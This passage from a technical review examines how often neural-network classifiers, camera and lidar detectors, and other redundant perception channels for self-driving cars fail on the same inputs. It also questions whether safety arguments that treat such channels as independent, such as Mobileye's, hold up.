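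Measurements on ordinary pictures can also overstate how much networks fail together on unusual ones. Two networks that rely on different patterns may make the same few errors on ordinary pictures, where both patterns work, but different errors on pictures where one pattern fails. This might be why the ResNet-50s trained on ordinary and repainted pictures had a κ of only 0.10 on edge drawings.

### Silhouettes, edge drawings and conflicting cues

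In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on 160 silhouettes, 160 edge drawings and 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict. One of these pictures has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, and only "cat" counts as correct. The conflicting pictures come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which proposed that convolutional networks recognise objects more by their texture than by their overall shape.

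Ten people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "chair". Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' answers to the same categories. For comparison, they used ordinary ImageNet photographs, which only two people had classified. The last two columns of the table are estimates that treat all the networks as equally accurate.

| Images | κ between networks | κ between people | Network accuracy | Human accuracy | Two networks both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
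|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.45 | 0.37 | 96% | 96% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Silhouettes | 0.67 | 0.48 | 45% | 75% | 47% | 30% |
| Edge drawings | 0.48 | 0.32 | 23% | 87% | 68% | 60% |
| Conflicting cues | 0.62 | 0.33 | 18% | 78% | 76% | 67% |

On every set of images, the networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's did. Lapses of attention may explain part of the difference, since a tired person can get an easy picture wrong, while a network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

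κ is almost the same for edge drawings as for ordinary photographs, but a second network is much less useful on the drawings. When one network is wrong about an ordinary photograph, another is right about half the time. On edge drawings, the other network is right only 12% of the time, and on pictures with conflicting cues only 7%. Most of this decline comes from the networks' lower accuracy. Even independent networks would both fail on 60% of the edge drawings.

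It is doubtful whether κ itself is higher on unusual images. The value of 0.45 for ordinary photographs is lower than the 0.6 to 0.7 that other studies found on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. Networks that are right 96% of the time also make few errors to compare, and Klein and colleagues showed that small tests tend to underestimate κ in that situation.

Networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, had a somewhat higher κ on average than networks from different families. But the highest value Geirhos and colleagues observed, 0.79, was for two networks from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. They also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. On pictures with conflicting cues, its κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.71.

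These values are high given how much the networks differ in accuracy. The weakest network recognised 24% of the silhouettes and the best 56%, so κ for that pair could not exceed 0.40. The average over all pairs was still 0.67.

Missing information can't explain most of these shared failures, because people recognised at least three-quarters of the pictures in every set. The networks must have failed because of what they had learned. Geirhos and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the κ between networks and people, which was close to zero for edge drawings and conflicting cues. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the average accuracies in the table, κ between a network and a person could not exceed 0.08 on edge drawings or 0.12 on conflicting cues. ResNet-50's value of 0.07 on conflicting cues is more than half of the maximum.

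### Fifty-two models and seventeen kinds of change

A year later, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image. The models included 24 standard convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained without labels, networks trained to resist deliberate pixel changes, and several models trained on much larger datasets. The new images included sketches, rotated pictures, and pictures with noise or reduced contrast. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers for comparison.

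Most models again made largely the same errors. On sketches, the standard networks, the vision transformers, the networks trained without labels and those trained to resist pixel changes formed one large cluster with high κ. A few models trained on far more data fell outside this cluster, especially CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and SWSL, two otherwise standard convolutional networks trained on 940 million pictures. Some of these models had a higher κ with people than with standard networks, which Geirhos and colleagues had not seen before.

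A large dataset was not enough on its own. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million pictures with machine-generated labels, was more accurate than people on the altered images overall, but its errors did not resemble theirs. Geirhos and colleagues also tried to find out what made CLIP different:

- They had CLIP relabel ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It coped no better with altered images than an ordinary ResNet-50, so better labels are unlikely to be the reason.
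- A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer did very badly on altered images, so the caption-matching objective isn't sufficient either. The objective and the architecture seem to work only in combination.

The models trained on large datasets may fall outside the cluster partly because they are more accurate. They made fewer errors on altered images, and a gap in accuracy between two networks limits how high κ can be. A network like CLIP would still be a useful backup for a standard network, since it must be right on many images that the standard network gets wrong, but the standard network would be much less useful as a backup for CLIP.

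The same limit partly explains another of their findings. On five kinds of image where people did better than most models, including sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. A network that recognises 23% of the edge drawings can have a κ of at most 0.08 with a person who recognises 87%, while a network that recognises 80% can reach 0.74.

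In a 2025 reanalysis, Klein and colleagues found that many of the differences between these models in κ with people were not statistically significant. Each test condition had only 160 to 640 images and usually four to six human participants. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable, though, and CLIP still came first. They recalculated the ranking 10,000 times from resampled data and compared each version with the original. On average, the share of model pairs in the same order exceeded the share in the opposite order by 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order.

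The reanalysis does not establish how precise the κ values between networks are, but those values are much larger, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the cluster. Because their precision is uncertain, small differences between models are a poor basis for choosing a second channel.

### New photographs of familiar objects

A car's camera will rarely see anything like silhouettes or repainted pictures. A new set of ordinary photographs, collected in much the same way as ImageNet's, is a milder and more realistic test. The 66 models studied by Mania and Sra lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it.

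For every group of three models, Mania and Sra measured how often each mixed result occurred, such as only the third model being right. In 95% of cases, the frequency on the new photographs was at most half a percentage point lower than on the old ones, and higher by at most a quarter of the old frequency plus half a percentage point.

We can use these limits to estimate how often both models fail on the same picture. For an average pair of models, exactly one was right on 15% of the original pictures, so this should happen on roughly 13% to 21% of the new ones. Each model's error rate is about 12 percentage points higher on the new pictures, so joint failures must rise from about 16% to between 26% and 30%. Most of the additional errors are therefore shared by both models.

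### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen to be especially hard for networks. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could occur and selected clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the networks' filter and 80 were included in the final set.

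Whether redundancy would help here depends on how other networks do on these pictures. Ordinary classifiers are usually right on at least 90% of standard ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes. If their errors were independent of the two ResNet-50s' errors, they should do about as well on ImageNet-A. The table shows the original results.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
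| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | about 2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on pictures of places | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 11.4% |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 19.0% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% |
| *People (estimate)* | *about 90%* |

A newly trained ResNet-50 fails on 98% of the pictures in ImageNet-A. In the five-step experiment by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, a retrained ResNet-50 failed on 83% of the ordinary pictures that the base network got wrong. The ImageNet-A figure is higher partly because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures on which two networks failed badly, so it applies to a ResNet-50's worst errors and not to its errors in general.

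Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a network first trained to recognise places might make less correlated errors, because other researchers had found that such networks learn different visual patterns. But after further training on ImageNet, the network did slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. A network first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k scored 9 percentage points higher than the ordinary one.

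The new architectures helped more than this, but the DeiT networks and the redesigned ResNet may simply be better classifiers, so their higher scores don't show that their remaining errors are different. The gains therefore don't necessarily contradict the evidence that training data matters more than architecture. DeiT's training also blended pairs of pictures, which alone raised a ResNet-50's score by about 4 points. DeiT-base still failed on 72% of the pictures, although Hendrycks and colleagues had not used a transformer to select them.

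Many of the errors involve misleading backgrounds. Networks associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different models make the same errors because they learn such shortcuts, which are regularities that work on the training pictures and similar test pictures but not elsewhere. If most training pictures of shovels contain snow, a transformer can learn to rely on the snow as easily as a convolutional network can.

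Networks have improved a lot on ImageNet-A since 2019. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that a medium-sized version of CLIP gets 50.1% right without training on ImageNet's labels. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet in the usual way raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 68% to 81% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A to 36.6%. With a gentler fine-tuning method, WISE-FT, its accuracy was 82.5% on ImageNet and 47.6% on ImageNet-A.

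If a developer chooses a web-trained network as a second channel because it handles unusual images well, fine-tuning it on the first channel's training data may improve its test results but make it worse at those images. This fits the earlier finding that fitting CLIP's final layer to ImageNet labels raised its error correlation with a ResNet-50. But joint failures on ordinary pictures became rarer in that case, so a developer needs to test on both ordinary and unusual images.

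The strongest current models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on 24 visual tasks, such as completing jigsaws and counting points. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the standard versions to 80.6% on versions designed to be unlike them, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 87.6% to 73.0%. If these two models made independent errors, they would both fail on about 0.9% of the standard questions and 5.2% of the unfamiliar ones, a more than fivefold increase. Accuracies alone don't show how often both models actually failed on the same question.

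### Deliberately altered pixels

Attackers can make a network fail by changing a picture's pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices. Pictures altered to fool one network often fool others too, which is further evidence that networks share weaknesses.

Researchers disagree about how often altered pictures that fool one network also fool others. Geirhos and colleagues write that these pictures typically transfer very well between different models, and see this as support for the shortcut explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a study of 18 networks in which most of the altered pictures fooled only networks of the same family. On either account, retraining the same design with a new seed would be a poor defence against an attacker.

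ImageNet-A is more relevant to accidental failures, because nobody altered its pictures and they fooled networks from every family that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Training networks to resist pixel changes doesn't seem to protect them against such pictures. A ResNet-50 trained this way got only 1.7% of ImageNet-A right, slightly less than an ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks coped worse with random distortions the more strongly they had been trained this way, and that rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

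## Do camera and lidar networks miss the same objects?

Nearly all the networks compared so far received the same pictures, but a lidar network receives the points where laser pulses hit something. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera network and a lidar network on the same street scenes and recorded which objects each one found. The two networks missed the same 31% of the objects. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed 21%.

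### What counts as a shared error

A detector's errors are harder to count than a classifier's, because the evaluator has to decide which predicted box belongs to which real object. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An object counts as found if a predicted box's IoU with its true box exceeds a chosen threshold. Detectors also give each box a confidence score, and boxes below a chosen score don't count.

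Cao and colleagues compared the boxes as seen from above and set both thresholds to 0.3. This rule is stricter for small objects. If a predicted box has the right size and direction but lies a distance d too far along a side of length s, then

IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

so d must stay below 0.54s. The box for a car 4.5 metres long can be 2.4 metres off, but the box for a pedestrian who takes up 0.7 metres can be only 38 centimetres off. A network that places the pedestrian half a metre too far away has therefore "missed" them, even though the car might brake in time.

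This rule probably penalises camera networks more because they have to infer distance from flat pictures. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), the best ones at the time could reliably estimate a vehicle's distance only to within several metres. *Bridging the View Disparity Between Radar and Camera Features* (2022) explains that the official score for nuScenes, the main dataset in the experiment, uses the distance between box centres on the ground instead of IoU.

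False alarms are harder to compare than misses. Two detectors share a false alarm if both report a nonexistent object in the same place. But nobody can count the places where a detector rightly reported nothing, so there is no natural error rate to put into the product rule. Cao and colleagues measured only misses. *VaLID* (2024) reports that a lidar network produced false alarms at every level of confidence on KITTI, another set of street scenes, while two camera networks' false alarms were distributed differently across confidence levels. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore not remove all the lidar network's false alarms, but these distributions don't show how many a camera network would also produce.

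### One camera network and one lidar network

The nuScenes recordings come from cars in Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Cao and colleagues ran StreamPETR on the camera images and TransFusion-L on the lidar data. The test covered 187,544 labelled objects in 6,019 frames. StreamPETR had a mean average precision (mAP) of 55.0% and TransFusion-L 65.5%. This score falls with both misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

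| | Lidar network finds it | Lidar network misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera network finds it** | 37.8% | 8.6% | 46.4% |
| **Camera network misses it** | 22.4% | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| **Total** | 60.2% | 39.8% | 100% |

Cao and colleagues published the four shares inside the table, and the comparison with independence is calculated from them here. If the two networks missed objects independently, both would miss 0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3% of the objects. Joint misses are 1.46 times as common as that, and the correlation between the two networks' misses (ρ) is about 0.40.

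The lidar network finds 42% of the objects that the camera network misses, compared with 60% of all objects. The camera network finds 22% of the objects that the lidar network misses, compared with 46% of all objects. Each network is a useful backup for the other, but a much weaker one than it would be if their misses were independent.

The miss rates are high partly because the test includes distant objects. Cao and colleagues put the range limit of the two sensors at about 50 metres. The next table shows the same calculation for each distance.

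| Distance | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Ratio | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 | 0.51 |

The correlation is lowest for the nearest objects, yet the ratio of joint misses to the number predicted by the product rule is highest there. This is because the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates. Beyond 50 metres, the camera network misses 77% of objects, so the ratio could not exceed 1.3 even if the camera network missed everything the lidar network missed. Within 10 metres, the ratio could reach 5.3.

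### Which objects do both networks miss?

Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, which creates some correlation by itself, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The overall results match those for the four distance bands if the bands contain about 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects. With those shares, networks that erred independently within each band would both miss 23.6% of all objects. Distance therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap between the 21.3% expected if the networks erred independently overall and the 31.2% observed. The rest comes from differences among objects in the same band.

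One of these differences is how many laser points hit the object. Both networks missed 91% of the objects that were more than 50 metres away and had fewer than five lidar points. Both found 89% of the cars that were within 30 metres and had at least 50 points. Cao and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which networks would find an object, and found that being both far away and sparsely covered hurts detection more than the two effects added together.

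The kind of object matters too.

| Object | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ | Camera network's misses that the lidar network finds | Lidar network's misses that the camera network finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 | 46% | 19% |
| Truck | 26.4% | 14.8% | 0.51 | 48% | 10% |
| Pedestrian | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 | 36% | 27% |
| Bicycle | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 | 29% | 24% |
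| Traffic cone | 38.7% | 29.4% | 0.37 | 27% | 30% |

Camera and lidar misses are less correlated for small objects than for larger ones, but the two networks are more likely to both miss a small object. Judging by the correlation ρ alone, one would wrongly conclude that redundancy protects pedestrians better than cars.

Cao and colleagues emphasise that only the camera network finds 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. This is partly because the lidar network misses a much larger share of cones than of trucks. Among the objects that the lidar network misses, the camera network finds cones at three times the rate of trucks. The lidar network finds 7 percentage points more objects than the camera network in front of the car and 20 points more behind it, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens. A different arrangement of cameras could therefore change the overlap even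 if the networks stayed the same.

### How well do these numbers carry over?

The results come mainly from one pair of networks, but Cao and colleagues also tested the same lidar network with two weaker camera networks, FCOS3D and BEVFormer. The share of pedestrians that only the camera network found was 6.4% with FCOS3D, 9.5% with BEVFormer and 13.7% with StreamPETR, the camera network in the main pair. Since the lidar network missed the same pedestrians each time, joint misses must have fallen from 44.4% to 41.3% and then to 37.1%. For cars, they fell only from 25.7% to 23.0%. A better camera network therefore reduces joint misses, but most of them remained even after a large improvement.

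The threshold tests are less informative about independence. Cao and colleagues changed the required IoU to 0.25 and 0.5 and the confidence threshold to 0.2 and 0.4. The main rules linking an object's features to the result stayed largely the same, and their prediction model was about as accurate as before. But the joint miss rate could still have changed. Requiring an IoU of 0.5 would count some badly placed boxes as misses, which could raise or lower ρ depending on whether the other network found those objects.

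On KITTI, 11.2% of pedestrians and 3.8% of cars were found only by the camera network. On Waymo's dataset, the shares were 14.8% and 5.1%. These results are close to the nuScenes values, but they are not enough to calculate ρ.

Both networks also learned from the same nuScenes training scenes and labels, so training them on separately collected data might reduce the overlap in the objects they miss. But the recordings were synchronised, so the results provide little evidence about technical faults such as frozen or delayed frames. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help against faults that corrupt the data before the system combines its sensors.

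The evidence is weaker than the number of objects suggests. nuScenes has about 40 labelled frames per scene, so the 6,019 test frames come from about 150 scenes, and the same parked car can be counted dozens of times.

Single-frame miss rates are also a poor measure of danger, because a car normally tracks objects over time and can follow one through a few missed frames. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row, and another five lead to a crash. If both networks missed a nearby object in 5.2% of frames, and the misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of nine misses in a row would be about three in a trillion. If they instead missed the same 5.2% of objects in every frame, the tracker would lose all of them.

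The truth lies between these extremes, probably far from the first. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* assumes that a detector makes consistent errors on the same object in the same surroundings. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, give physical reasons for repeated errors, such as a low sun, a gust of rain or a surface that reflects little, whose effects can each last several seconds. To assess a redundant system, developers would have to count how often both channels miss the same object for long enough to matter.

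### Would a second camera network do as well?

A ρ of 0.40 is lower than the roughly 0.7 for image classifiers that differ only in seed, but detection is a different task. Cao and colleagues did not report how often two camera networks miss the same objects, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from the lidar and how much from having a second network.

Nagao and Machida, in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared several networks on the same 2,000 camera images, which they recorded in CARLA, a driving simulator that labels every object automatically. They required an IoU of 0.5 for a detection to match an object. They extended two of Machida's measures from classifiers to detectors. Coverage is the share of cases that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that all versions get right. For each image, they listed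 all the real objects and every false alarm from any detector, calculated both shares from that list, and then averaged over the images. A detector gets a false alarm right by not reporting it.

With this definition, coverage can rise even if the second detector is useless. Suppose an image contains ten objects and detector A finds eight, with no false alarms. Its coverage is 80%. Detector B misses the same two objects and reports ten that don't exist. These false alarms bring the list to 20 entries, and both detectors are wrong on only two, so coverage rises to 90%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that two detectors find different objects.

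Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. The table shows four of these pairs, with a rough estimate of ρ that assumes both detectors in a pair make the same number of errors. YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n belong to the same family.

| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Both wrong | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9% | 67.8% | 7.1% | 0.2 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 90.4% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.4 |
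| SSD and YOLOv5n | 84.2% | 70.2% | 15.8% | 0.6 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 85.5% | 76.8% | 14.5% | 0.7 |

The estimates probably understate shared misses, because a false alarm enters the list only if at least one detector gets it wrong. They also can't be compared with the 0.40 for camera and lidar, which includes no false alarms.

In Nagao and Machida's results, coverage seems to depend more on which detectors are in a pair than on how much they differ. Every pair that includes FCOS or RT-DETR has a coverage above 90%. All six pairs made up only of SSD and the YOLO detectors are between 84% and 86%, although SSD has a different architecture from the others. Nagao and Machida concluded that different architectures give higher coverage, but that explanation fits their results no better.

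High coverage did not guarantee better detection either. When Nagao and Machida accepted every object that FCOS or SSD reported, mAP was 55.1%, lower than the 57.0% of FCOS alone. The best pair reached 59.1%, compared with 58.8% for RetinaNet, the best single detector. A vote of four detectors reached 60.9%, but adding SSD as a fifth lowered this to 55.9%.

### Voting on traffic signs and in simulated traffic

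*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the errors of three classifiers overlap, then tests redundant detectors in CARLA. The classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, had an average error rate of 6.3% on 12,630 pictures of German traffic signs. For each pair, Wen and colleagues divided the number of shared errors by the weaker network's total errors. The average across the pairs, which they call α, was 0.44.

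If the errors were independent, α would equal the lower of the two error rates, which averages 5% across the three pairs. The measured α is about nine times as large. Because the networks differ in accuracy, α could have reached at most 0.65, even if the weaker network had made every error the better one made.

Wen and colleagues used α to calculate how reliable different combinations would be. If p is the error rate, a majority vote of three networks fails with probability

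3αp(1 − α) + α²p

With the measured values, this formula gives a failure rate of 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.3% of a single network. Wen and colleagues instead report a reliability of 98.9%, or a failure rate of 1.1%. That number follows only if the first term contains p twice and α is 0.37, so it looks like a mistake.

This mistake favours the group of three, so their finding that two networks can be more reliable than three doesn't depend on it. The finding depends on counting only wrong answers as failures. When two networks disagree, the system gives no answer, so it fails only when both are wrong, which happens on αp = 2.8% of the pictures. With the same α, exactly one network would be wrong on another 7%, and the system would give no answer for those. Giving no answer helps only if the car can safely wait for the next picture.

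In the driving test, the car used three versions of YOLOv5 to detect other vehicles while Wen and colleagues corrupted the networks' weights. The car collided in 33 of 40 runs. When the system also reloaded one network from a safe copy every three seconds, it had no collisions in 40 runs. This is good evidence that reloading helps against corrupted software, but it doesn't show that uncorrupted networks fail independently. The injected faults affected the networks one after another, whereas a hard scene can make them all fail at once.

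The voting rule was also strict. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the test in which two networks agreed on an object only if they gave it the same label and their boxes had an IoU above 0.8. Two boxes of the same size miss that threshold if one is shifted sideways by just over 11% of its width, so two networks could both detect the car ahead and still be counted as disagreeing.

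### Several views of the same object

Adding a second viewpoint is a smaller change than adding a second kind of sensor, but it also reduces the overlap in errors. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional digits to five angles, flattened each view into a picture and trained one small network per angle. The average ρ was about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for their five networks that all saw the same pictures of letters.

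The table compares the two groups. All the networks trained separately, without a penalty for shared errors.

| | Same pictures of letters | Five views of digits | Independent networks, 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single networks | about 91% | 70–82% | 75% |
| At least one of five right | 96% | 97% | 99.9% |
| At least three of five right | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Accuracy of summed probabilities | 92% | 89% | – |

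The networks trained on the five views were much weaker than the letter networks, but they gained more from being combined. Summing their probabilities gave an accuracy of 89%, 7 percentage points above the best single network, while the letter networks gained about 1 point. Each of the five networks was wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, and all five were wrong on 3%, about 30 times the 0.1% expected for independent networks.

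The low accuracy weakens the comparison. Ordinary digits are easier to recognise than letters, but the networks did badly here because flattening a rotated digit hides part of its shape, and perhaps because they had only 10,000 training examples. Poorly trained networks may make more haphazard errors, which overlap less, so ρ might not stay at 0.25 if each network were as accurate as the letter networks. Gottschalk and colleagues add that their findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidars and radars.

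Nagao and Machida placed five simulated cameras side by side, with the outermost 1.2 metres apart, and ran YOLOv8n on all of them. Coverage rose from 80.6% for the centre camera to 90.3% for all five, but mAP fell from 52.2% to 38.7% or less, depending on the voting rule. Much of this loss may have occurred because they scored every camera against the objects visible to the centre camera, and boxes from a shifted view don't line up with the true boxes in that view. The system has to convert all detections to shared spatial coordinates before one camera can make up for objects another misses.

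### Radar and bad weather

Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain better than light does. But *TransCAR* (2023) found that the ordinary automotive radar in nuScenes missed 36% of the labelled cars and 78% of the labelled pedestrians in the training scenes. The radar's vertical field of view is small, and its wide beams make small objects hard to detect. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) concludes that networks using only cameras generally perform much better than those using only radar.

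Even in the best case, such a radar would be hardly better than the lidar as a backup for the camera. If the radar misses 78% of pedestrians and StreamPETR misses 58%, they must miss at least 36% in common, however different their errors are. The camera and lidar networks missed 37% in common. The estimate is rough because the radar and StreamPETR miss rates come from different nuScenes scenes, and it doesn't apply to newer "4D" radars, which also measure height.

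Cao and colleagues left weather and lighting out of their analysis because these vary from scene to scene and can't explain why a network finds one pedestrian in a rainy frame and misses another. This is a serious omission for redundancy, because a condition that affects a whole scene can make both channels fail at once. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) predicts that in bad weather cameras will miss objects while lidars report objects that aren't there. But *RAF* (2026) points out that lidar and 4D radar both receive fewer reflections in bad weather, sometimes none from a given object, and that snow or rain can cover the camera lens. All three sensors can then miss the same object.

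*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) compared combinations of camera, lidar and 4D radar in different weather. Combinations that included both lidar and 4D radar did best in fog and snow, while camera and lidar alone did much worse in rain and snow than in dry weather. In one example, the system still found every vehicle after the researchers removed all the lidar data from the area ahead. In *RAF*, adding a camera to lidar and 4D radar raised average precision by up to 7.4 percentage points.

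These gains show that the sensors don't all miss the same objects, but not how strongly their misses are correlated. A combined score can fall in bad weather because each sensor gets worse, even if the errors remain independent. Measuring the correlation would require running a separate network on each sensor and counting how often the networks miss the same object in each kind of weather.

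## Can redundant perception channels be claimed to be independent?

The measured correlations between networks' errors are well above zero, but some developers treat channels with different sensors as independent when they calculate how safe a car is and how much testing it needs. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published the most detailed argument for doing this.

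### From a billion hours to 100,000 examples

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, proposes that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a single system fails no more than once in a billion hours, a company would have to record over a billion hours of driving, roughly what 3.3 million American drivers do in a year.

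They proposed three subsystems instead, each built separately and based on a different technology. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a real danger or detect one that doesn't exist (a "ghost"). The car makes either mistake only if at least two subsystems make it at once.

The argument doesn't need exact independence. For any two subsystems, and separately for misses and ghosts, it needs

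P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

for some constant c, a condition they call "one side c-approximate" independence. It is one-sided because errors that coincide less often than chance predicts do no harm. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with a probability of at most p, any given pair misses the same danger with a probability of at most cp². There are three pairs, so the majority misses a danger with a probability of at most 3cp². Ghosts add another 3cp², which makes 6cp² in total. With c = 1, a target of one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000. Each subsystem would then need on the order of 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

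The argument for a small c is based on the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera is affected by bad weather but is unlikely to be confused by metal. Bad weather also affects lidars, but the three researchers expect it to cause ghosts rather than misses, so cameras and lidars would rarely make the same kind of error. They add that a lidar in fog would signal so many dangers that the car would drive slowly, which would make an unnecessary emergency stop fairly harmless.

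In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel and Mobileye, calculated how often two channels would fail together, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar. Weast assumed that each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and multiplied the two rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. Weast described this as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it would be 2,000 times safer based on the paper's estimate that human drivers have one injury accident per 50,000 hours.

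Mobileye still uses the product rule in its description of its safety methodology. The company says that separating the camera from the radar and lidar makes the two subsystems more independent, so the chance that both overlook a critical object is the product of their individual chances. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the page on its two-channel design, claims that tens of thousands of hours of validation data will be enough, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data early. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes Shashua comparing the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash simultaneously. That is true of software bugs, but a shared physical cause, such as falling into water, would disable both phones.

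Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's slides in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* are more careful and list independence as an assumption. They also extend the argument to questions that a majority can't settle, such as where the lane is. A "primary" system proposes an answer, a "guardian" checks it, and a "fallback" supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. The combination fails only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the combined failure probability is at most about 3ε², or 3 in a million for ε = 1 in 1,000.

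The same slides give a separate reason for training each sensor's system on its own. In a simplified example, radar and lidar each give the wrong answer with probability ε. The camera is equally accurate, but its answer is much harder to decode. A network trained on all three at once soon learns to use radar and lidar, then makes almost no progress on the camera. When radar and lidar disagree, it has to guess, so its error rate stays at about ε. A majority vote of three separately trained systems has an error rate of about 3ε². This is a good argument for separate training, but it is not evidence of independence, because the example assumes that the three errors are independent.

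### What a small correlation does

For two channels with the same failure probability p, the joint failure probability is p² + ρp(1 − p). When failures are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Suppose each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on 1 input in 100 million. If the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.01, both fail on about 1 in a million, a hundred times as often. If ρ is 0.5, both fail on about 1 in 20,000, so adding the second channel only halves the failure rate. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a joint rate that is right to within a factor of two only if ρ is no higher than the failure rate of a single channel, 0.0001.

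In Weast's example, a ρ of 0.01 would cut the time between joint failures from 100 million hours to about 1 million. Weast points out that a million cars with that failure rate would have an accident every hour, which society might not accept.

Weast's multiplication also depends on the unit of time. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, but in the same second only once in 360 billion hours. If failures are brief and independent, Weast's estimate is therefore too pessimistic. The choice of unit doesn't affect the rate of failures with a shared cause. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other channel, both fail together from such causes once in a million hours.

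The constant c in the 2017 argument conceals the same problem. For two channels with equal failure rates, the smallest c that satisfies the condition is

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

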